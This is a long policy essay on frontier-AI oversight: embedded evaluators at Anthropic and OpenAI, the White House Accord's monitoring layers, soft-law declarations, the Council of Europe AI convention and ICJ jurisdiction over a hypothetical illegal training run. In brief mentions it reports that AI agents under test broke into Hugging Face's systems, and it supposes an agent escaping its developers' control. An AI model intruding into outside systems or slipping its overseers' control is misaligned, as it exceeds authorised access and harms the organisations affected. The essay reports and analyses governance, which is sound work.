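Peer pressure is easier to see in the companies' next promises. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes his proposal that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which Anthropic committed to doing at once. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same for his company that day. Because a rival had promised first, Altman had to either match the promise or explain why he wouldn't.

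Negotiating the details was harder. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, and on 15 October it announced that it had given access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ in several ways.

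| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Contact with staff** | Anthropic describes the access as like an employee's, including conversations with staff | OpenAI approves the employees in advance, and assessors can ask for others |
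| **Publication** | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

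Few outside researchers thought that this amounted to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

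*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) probably gives the fairest reading. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but he thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. A company that has made several voluntary promises can choose which one to measure itself against. OpenAI linked the programme to a weaker promise, the accord it had signed at the White House, and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September. By contrast, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites both Amodei's essay and the accord.

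Even limited access is better than what the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had in the summer. According to Mother Jones, they spent six days on site in total and had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own.

Formal access is of little use to outside evaluators if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

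### What the evaluators found

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examines the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with AI systems speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without an outsider's access to internal data, the public would have had only Anthropic's judgement to go on.

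METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for a companion report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The study began before Amodei's pledge and was separate from the embedded programme, but it shows that evaluators with good access can produce such estimates.

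Outsiders cannot fully check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious and would also apply to international inspectors.

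Gyges had argued before any of this that METR could not restrain Anthropic. He thought it had too few staff and no power that Anthropic could not take away, and he pointed to METR's own admission that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic about its threshold weakens the charge that it is too close to the company to be useful, but does not remedy its lack of power. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for an authority that can give the bank orders. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, similarly concedes that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

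Meanwhile, Anthropic has kept developing its models at the faster pace. This does not break Amodei's September promise, because the only commitment he made for Anthropic alone was to the evaluators, and he wanted the slowdown to be collective. Most of the acceleration METR measured also came before his essay. But the only step Anthropic has taken alone does not slow it down, as one would expect from a company that fears losing ground.

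### The White House Accord

The accord that OpenAI cited is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company should establish:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems;
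- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no regulatory requirement, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not appoint a common auditor or agree on a single method of testing, so each company can choose its own examiner. Anthropic's choices include Accenture, which Anthropic will pay for the work and which already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

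CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials followed up with the companies at a meeting on 3 December and announced a timetable. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how they will introduce the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee. It was too early to count compliance when officials announced these deadlines, but the dates make the Accord more precise than the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring whether the companies carried them out.

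Fear of regulation only partly explains the Accord. The president who asked for it wants companies to police themselves, so they had little reason to expect a federal statute from him if they refused. But they faced pressure from elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into the industry, and California sued OpenAI the week it named its assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The lawsuit cannot have prompted the assessments, because OpenAI was already finalising the contracts in October, but the prospect of such lawsuits may have. Signing was also easy. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, could sign without contradicting himself, because the four layers do not limit how fast anyone builds or how large a model may be.

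### Whether there is too much soft law

The Accord added to a long list of voluntary commitments. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and further declarations followed at Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. The fourth summit in the series produced the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, a non-binding text on inclusive and human-centred AI. The philosopher Luciano Floridi counts 88 endorsers in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, though other sources give different counts. His figure includes international organisations as well as countries, so it is not directly comparable with the 28 at Bletchley.

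Floridi argues that the surplus of declarations weakens all of them, and compares it with printing money. A first declaration can settle an agenda and a second may reinforce it, but by the tenth or twentieth, with no binding rule in sight, companies and governments have learned that nothing happens to those who ignore them. He also warns that powerful companies and states can pick whichever forum suits them, and that the public may feel protected and stop demanding real regulation.

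He does not object to all soft law. "Iterative" soft law, in his terms, prepares the way for binding rules, as decades of non-binding guidelines did for Europe's data protection regulation. "Substitutive" soft law takes their place. He suggests four signs that drafters are writing the iterative kind:

1. The text includes an expiry date or a review.
2. The drafters present it as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timetable.
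3. It gives particular duties to identifiable actors.
4. It requires some monitoring or reporting.

A text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive. Floridi puts the UNESCO recommendation and the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi mostly in that group. He makes a partial exception for the OECD principles, because they are part of an existing system of peer review.

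Defenders of soft law can reply that every new regime begins untidily. Governments did not create the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1957 or agree the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, more than two decades after the first nuclear explosions. Floridi anticipates this objection and answers that AI changes within months, so governments have less time to consolidate their rules, and that the states and companies best placed to consolidate them gain most from the disorder. His second point is stronger, but it suggests that the surplus of declarations may be a symptom of powerful states not wanting binding limits, in which case reducing the number of declarations will not change their position.

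A better reply to Floridi is that the safety frameworks companies voluntarily promised at the Seoul summit became a legal duty within about 18 months. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and that companies can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires one. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Floridi writes that his argument would fail if successive declarations made binding agreements between states more likely. These laws do not quite meet that test, because California and the EU made them for their own markets and no new treaty followed. But they suggest that he is too quick to treat the Seoul commitments as a substitute for binding rules.

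The White House Accord is a mixed case by his four signs. The signatories gave duties to named companies and their boards, and there are now dates and internal reports. On the most important sign, they agreed only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and they set no timetable.

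## What existing and proposed AI treaties oblige states to do

The companies behind the White House Accord left legislation for later. Governments have concluded only one treaty on AI in general, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Its drafters were concerned with how AI affects people's rights and political institutions, not with limiting how capable a model may become.

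### Whom the Council of Europe convention covers

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) sets stricter obligations for AI used by public bodies than for AI used by companies. Under Article 3, a state must apply the convention to AI used by its own authorities, such as software that decides benefit claims, and by contractors acting for them. For other private companies, the state only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose.

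When a state signs or ratifies the convention, it declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which the text does not define. It may change its declaration at any time. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Rotenberg (2025), who took part in the drafting, presents these as two ways of complying with the treaty.

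By October 2026, only three signatories had declared whether they would apply the convention's principles to companies or take other appropriate measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the principles to companies. Ukraine will take other measures, which it did not specify. The European Union will apply the principles through its AI Act to companies that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU.

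Two of the convention's three exclusions concern defence and national security. The convention does not cover matters of national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. No clause assigns anyone to check a government's claim that national security is at stake, so each government will probably decide for itself.

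The third exclusion, for research and development, matters most for frontier AI. The convention does not apply to systems that are not yet available for use, unless someone tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run would therefore normally fall outside the convention, however large it was. A lawyer could argue that the convention covers the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because an intrusion can expose personal data, but that argument would depend on the testing, regardless of the model's size.

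### What the parties would have to do

Most of the convention's duties require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some aim, such as protecting privacy or preventing discrimination. The word "maintain" means that a government whose existing laws are good enough can comply fully without doing anything new.

Some duties are weaker still. Parties must take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, and must promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate". Article 16 is more concrete. It requires each party to have measures for identifying, documenting and reducing the risks of AI systems, including tests before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also assess whether to impose a moratorium or ban on uses incompatible with human rights, but each government decides which uses those are.

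Article 14, on remedies, gives individuals more than any other article. Parties must offer people effective remedies when AI leads to a violation of their human rights, but only as far as their other international obligations already require. More specifically, parties must ensure that anyone significantly affected by an AI system can get enough information to contest the decision and has a real chance to complain to the competent authorities. A person refused a benefit by an algorithm could use both protections, but the complaint would go to a national authority.

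Supervision is mostly national too. Under Article 26, each party sets up or designates at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A Conference of the Parties can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention. Each state reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. This reporting system resembles the OECD's peer review on bribery, but the convention does not provide for visits by examiners or a published verdict on each country. The Conference will decide how demanding the reports should be.

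Under Article 29, parties that disagree about what the convention means must seek a settlement "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which may include the Conference. A state that does not want to go before a judge can keep negotiating instead.

Several things that people may expect of a binding AI treaty are missing. No clause in the convention:

- limits the computing, capability or autonomy of a model;
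- lets foreign or international inspectors into a company or a data centre;
- creates a court, or lets one party take another to an existing court without its consent;
- allows an individual to complain to an international body;
- sets a penalty for a state that breaks the convention;
- imposes duties on companies directly.

The closest thing to a sanction in the AI convention is a power to restrict a party's role in the Conference if that party has left the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the organisation's statute. Breaching the convention itself does not trigger this power. Any party may also withdraw without giving a reason, and its withdrawal takes effect three to four months later.

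Suppose State A and State B had joined this convention instead of the example treaty, and State A's developer carried out its enormous training run in secret. If State B complained, State A could answer that the convention does not apply because the model is not yet available for use. If the army had ordered the model, State A could add that defence is excluded. Even if State B rebutted both answers, it would still have to show that State A's measures were not "appropriate", and it could do so only in talks that State A could prolong for years.

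### Why the convention does not yet bind anyone

The convention enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. The convention is therefore not yet in force, contrary to what some websites say. It is designed as hard law, but so far its signatories are obliged at most not to defeat its object and purpose.

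The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from states that are. None of the EU's 27 members has signed in its own name. Unless one does, those three ratifications must come from the 15 other European signatories, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The convention would enter into force more than three months after the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 15 January 2027, for example, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

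Reported numbers of signatories differ because some people count the EU as one signatory and others count its 27 member states. Rotenberg used the second method to give a figure of 37 for January 2025, and the same method would now give 47. The larger number makes support look broad, but it doesn't show how many signatories have ratified, and the decision to sign was unusually easy for the EU because it already had the AI Act.

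More ratifications would bring the convention into force but would not clarify its duties. Clearer duties would strengthen State B's argument, but there would still be no judge to hear it. A judge applying the present text would often have to decide what "appropriate" means with little guidance.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have talked for longer about a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that the discussion began with a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. A year later it moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons.

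The latest conference under that treaty ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to limit machines' ability to kill without human control. The states at the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that they left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

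The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Campaigners said that most countries supported work towards a new treaty, and they blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. Much the same had happened at the 2021 review conference, where the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported the Swiss delegation's complaint that some countries were abusing the consensus rule to block changes.

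The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and its majorities on military AI have been very large. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with Russia and India voting against and China among the 8 abstentions (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). In the resolution, the committee stressed the urgency of the problem and asked for a report. In December 2025 the full Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, with Russia and the United States both voting against.

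The UN General Assembly also voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the nine. These are four of the Security Council's five permanent members. They may have opposed the resolution because of its other clauses, so their votes do not prove that they want to hand nuclear decisions to machines. The Assembly cannot oblige states to comply with the demand.

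When a few states block consensus on a draft treaty, the majority can take it to a forum that decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote. Russia and India abstained, and neither has joined since. Voting can produce a treaty sooner, but it cannot secure the consent of the states that build the weapons. Campaigners answer that a treaty among willing states can still put pressure on the rest, as the ban on anti-personnel mines did. That may work for a weapon that armies can do without, but it seems less likely to work for one that the major military powers expect to depend on.

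### Proposals for wider rules

Outside the weapons talks, politicians and scientists have proposed broader agreements, but none has yet become a draft treaty for governments to negotiate. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 (Semafor, *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter*, 2025).

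The signatories cannot commit any state, and the agreement they asked for could be either a declaration or a treaty. Governments' obligations would depend on which lines they drew. Requiring those lines to be "verifiable" would rule out many candidates. For instance, inspectors could check a ban on connecting AI to nuclear launch systems only if governments opened some of their most secret facilities.

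On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a declaration, reproduced in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They called on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

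*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the declaration as a call for binding international oversight, but the word "binding" does not appear in the declaration. The tests are "mandatory", but the signatories ask companies to include them in their own protocols and do not promise to legislate. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) is closer to the text. It notes that the declaration is not a binding regulation, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

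Some of the vagueness was deliberate. enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report on Stubb's interview with Politico, quotes him as personally preferring a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted to leave the matter open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN. This is sensible diplomacy if the aim is to bring in Washington, but it also means the signatories have not agreed on what to build.

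France and the United Kingdom were not on the first list of signatories. Both joined a further declaration in Paris on 9 November, along with seven other states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers also commit to having ways to shut down models within their control, even during training.

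These promises are firmer than those in the September declaration and specify who is to carry them out. The Paris text is still soft law because it is a diplomatic statement. A developer in a country without safety standards could sign it and have nothing to comply with. The signatories were more cautious about international arrangements, recognising only the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for reporting incidents would help.

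Singapore's idea is the only one of these that would necessarily lead to hard law. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar's headline describes this as a proposal, which is slightly stronger than what Balakrishnan said. A framework convention normally sets out general principles and institutions and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN climate convention did. States that ratified one on AI would be bound by it, but their obligations might be limited at first. The Council of Europe's convention is also a framework convention.

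Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money involved. He wanted tests before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and perhaps an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also insisted that every state should have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models.

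That condition could determine how many states join. Dwan, who helped negotiate a UN agreement on digital cooperation in 2024, recalled in her conversation with Goldberg that some developing countries had resisted language on AI safety. They suspected that rich states would use it to deny them the technology, which was also how they viewed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. She thinks agreement on the need to discuss safety has grown since. A treaty that froze the present distribution of computing would probably revive the suspicion.

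### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Finnish-Norwegian call or the Paris Declaration. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, but has not ratified it. China could not sign the convention because only the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to write it were eligible. Other states can join only after it enters into force, and only if every party agrees to invite them.

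China's government says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated this in late September, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This preference concerns where states should negotiate and does not commit China to any particular limit. The American government has been more open about its dislike of new UN processes, and voted against even informal exchanges on military AI.

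The US and Chinese governments have been more willing to talk to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. It also announced a separate channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

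In November Bessent said the dialogue had been established. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they were setting up the channel so that each could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Neither government has presented any of this as a treaty, and exchanging best practices does not oblige anyone to adopt them.

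The arrangement's vagueness may be a greater weakness than its lack of legal force. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, the incident channel has no starting date, and it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. If Chinese engineers lost control of an agent for an hour, officials in Beijing could, without breaking any promise, decide that the incident was not serious enough to report.

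In 1972, after years of near-collisions between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a much more specific treaty on incidents at sea. It set out which manoeuvres captains should avoid, including mock attacks on the other side's ships, and which signals they should use. It had no court or inspectors, but naval officers from the two countries met every year to go through complaints. Both navies wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the rules were precise enough for each to see whether the other was complying. American and Chinese officials could write similar rules for AI incidents without first agreeing on a treaty, provided that each government wants the other's warnings enough to give its own.

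## When an international court can hear a case and what follows its judgment

Annual meetings like those between the American and Soviet navies can settle a complaint only while both governments want to settle it. If State A refuses to discuss its developer's training run, State B will probably look for a court. The obvious one is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the UN's principal court, where 15 judges decide legal disputes between states. Its judgments are binding, but it can hear a case only if both states consent, and it cannot itself make the loser comply.

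### How a state consents

Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the treaty that governs the court. All members therefore have access to the court, but membership alone does not entitle one to sue another. Under Article 34, only states can be parties to a case, so State B could not sue the developer. Under Article 36, the court could hear a claim against State A only if State A had consented, which it could do in three main ways.

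Two governments could sign a special agreement to send a single dispute to the court, as Burkina Faso and Niger did over their border. Governments tend to do this when both prefer a ruling to prolonged disagreement. A government whose AI developer is halfway through a secret training run would have little reason to sign.

State A might instead have consented in advance through a clause in a treaty. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2025), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, count hundreds of treaties with such a clause, including the Genocide Convention. If the example treaty had one, State A would have accepted the court's jurisdiction by ratifying. Some states ratify a treaty but opt out of its court clause, as the United States and China did with the Genocide Convention. The drafters would therefore also have to forbid opting out.

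Last, a state can make a standing declaration under Article 36(2) accepting the court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has made one. Lawyers call this "compulsory jurisdiction", although making the declaration is voluntary. Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the number to 75 (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Of the Security Council's permanent members, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force. Russia has never made one, and China's present government does not recognise the one its predecessor made in 1946. France and the United States ended theirs after other states sued them.

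Many declarations also contain exceptions. The British one excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council have also consented to the court's jurisdiction over the case, and a government could write a similar exception for AI. Germany amended its declaration in October 2025 in response to Nicaragua's case against it over Gaza (Marquardt, 2026, *Necessitated Negotiations*). Canada has required at least six months' written notice of a case since 2023, one of several changes that Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards as an effective withdrawal. A developer could finish most training runs in that time, before State B was allowed to file.

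A state that is sued can also rely on an exception in the declaration of the state suing it. In 1957 Norway defeated a French claim this way, using an exception in France's declaration that let France decide for itself which matters were domestic. State B could likewise lose its case because of an exception it wrote to protect itself.

A state can file a case without the other state's prior consent and invite it to accept the court's jurisdiction. Mali did this in September 2025 over a drone it accuses Algeria of destroying. The court forwarded the application to Algeria but did not enter it on its list of cases, according to the Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). If State A ignored such an invitation, State B's case would go no further.

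If State A had consented but now denied that its consent covered the dispute, the judges themselves would decide whether it did. State A could not stop the case by staying away, because Article 53 lets the court rule in a party's absence if the judges are satisfied that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

State A might also object that the training run had not harmed State B, but that argument is weaker than it used to be. In 2019, The Gambia sued Myanmar, thousands of miles away, over its treatment of the Rohingya minority. The court allowed the case because every party to the Genocide Convention has a common interest in preventing genocide. A treaty on dangerous training runs could plausibly create a similar common interest, especially if its text said so. But this doctrine only widens the group of states that can sue, and the court would still need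 State A's consent to hear the case.

### Whether State A answers for its developer

State B would next have to show that a private company's conduct counts as State A's under international law. It does if the company exercises governmental powers, if it acts on State A's instructions or under its direction or control, or if State A later adopts the conduct as its own. Headquarters in State A, taxes paid there and subsidies are not enough on their own.

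The judges have set a high standard for control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), they found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. But they did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because it had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. By that standard, cheap electricity and large government contracts would probably not make a training run State A's own act, but an order from its defence ministry to carry out that particular run probably would.

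State B has a better chance if it accuses State A of failing to act. A state must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other states from activities on its territory, a duty that lawyers call due diligence. The court found Albania responsible in 1949 after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the judges concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. In 2007 the court held that the massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken its separate duty to try to prevent it.

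Due diligence depends on what a government knew and could have done. State A might reply that it had passed a licensing law, inspected data centres and been deceived. If it had no licensing law, that defence would fail. The treaty's wording would also matter, because a promise that no unlicensed run will take place on a state's territory is stricter than a promise to "ensure" that companies obey a limit. An international tribunal held in 2011 that "ensure", in the rules on seabed mining, required states to make their best efforts, not to guarantee the result.

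State B would need evidence too, and the court has no inspectors. The judges can ask a party for documents, formally note a refusal and commission an expert enquiry, but an enquiry inside State A would need its government's help. In the Albanian case, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the place where the events took place. State B could likewise use satellite images and data on power consumption and chip purchases. This evidence might show that a data centre was running at full load, but it would probably not show whether the centre was training one model above the limit or serving millions of customers.

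### Interim orders and the length of a training run

*The Gambia v. Myanmar* began in November 2019, and the main hearings opened in January 2026. On that schedule, State A's developer would have finished the disputed model, and probably several successors, before a final judgment. The judges could still order State A to stop using the model or to have its weights deleted, but nobody could easily confirm that every copy was gone.

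State B would therefore ask at once for provisional measures, temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until the judgment. The judges can order these before deciding who is right. They ask whether they appear to have jurisdiction, whether the rights claimed are plausible and whether an order is urgently needed to prevent irreparable harm (Alexianu, 2024, *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply*). State B could argue that nobody can reliably undo the creation of a dangerous model. State A would answer that a model in a data centre has harmed no one.

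Recent requests have moved quickly.

| Case | Application filed | First interim order | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 |
| South Africa v. Israel | 29 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | 28 |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 |

Suppose that the training run takes 120 days, and that State B needs 60 of them to discover the run and prepare an application. An order 28 days later could still stop the last 32 days of the run. If the judges took 73 days, the run would end almost two weeks before the order.

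Interim orders are binding, though this was in doubt until 2001. In 1999, Arizona executed Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, despite an order that the United States should do everything it could to prevent the execution. Germany continued its case, and the court held that such orders create a legal duty. Since then, states have complied with them in only about half of cases, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). Russia, for example, refused an order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

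States have been much better at submitting the compliance reports that the judges request, and have done so every time. Since February 2026, a rule has required the court to publish these reports unless the judges accept a party's objection. Myanmar's twelve reports ran to almost 1,600 pages. Publication lets outsiders challenge a government's account, but State A could submit a long report about its licensing procedures while the training run continued.

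An order can be useful even if the losing state ignores it, because governments and courts elsewhere can act on it. Alexianu pointed out that Dutch human rights groups, which were suing to stop exports of aircraft parts to Israel, could use the international court's order to show that their government was on notice of possible crimes. A week later, a Dutch appeals court ordered a halt to the exports, mainly under existing rules on arms exports. The Dutch supreme court subsequently returned the decision to the government. If State A's developer depended on imported chips, an order from the international court could strengthen a legal challenge to export licences in the country supplying them.

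### Nicaragua v. United States

Nicaragua's case against the United States is the best-known example of a great power losing in The Hague and refusing to comply. The Reagan administration had armed the contras and had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued on 9 April 1984. Three days earlier, expecting the case, the United States had told the UN that its standing declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states. But in that declaration, made in 1946, the United States had promised six months' notice of termination. The judges held it to that promise and ruled in November that they could hear the case. The American government then withdrew from the proceedings, and in 1985 it gave notice that it was ending the declaration.

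Another exception in the American declaration did limit the case. It excluded disputes under a multilateral treaty unless every treaty party affected by the decision was also a party to the case. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice voted eleven to four to apply the exception. Since this prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter directly, they relied on customary law, which also forbids the use of force and intervention in another state. Customary law contains no computing limit, so if State A's declaration included the same exception, the judges could be left with no rule to apply to State B's claim.

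In June 1986 the court held that the United States had acted unlawfully, told it to stop and found that it owed compensation. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had voted for another $100 million in aid to the contras.

A judgment binds only the parties and only in that case. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, if one party fails to comply, the other may go to the Security Council. The Council can recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment, but it does not have to. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for full compliance. In October 1986, 11 of its 15 members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then voted by a large majority to call for compliance.

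Nicaragua never received compensation. After losing the 1990 election, the outgoing Sandinista majority passed a law to preserve the judgment and the country's right to be paid, as Revista Envío recounts. The new government, which needed American aid, dropped the claim in 1991.

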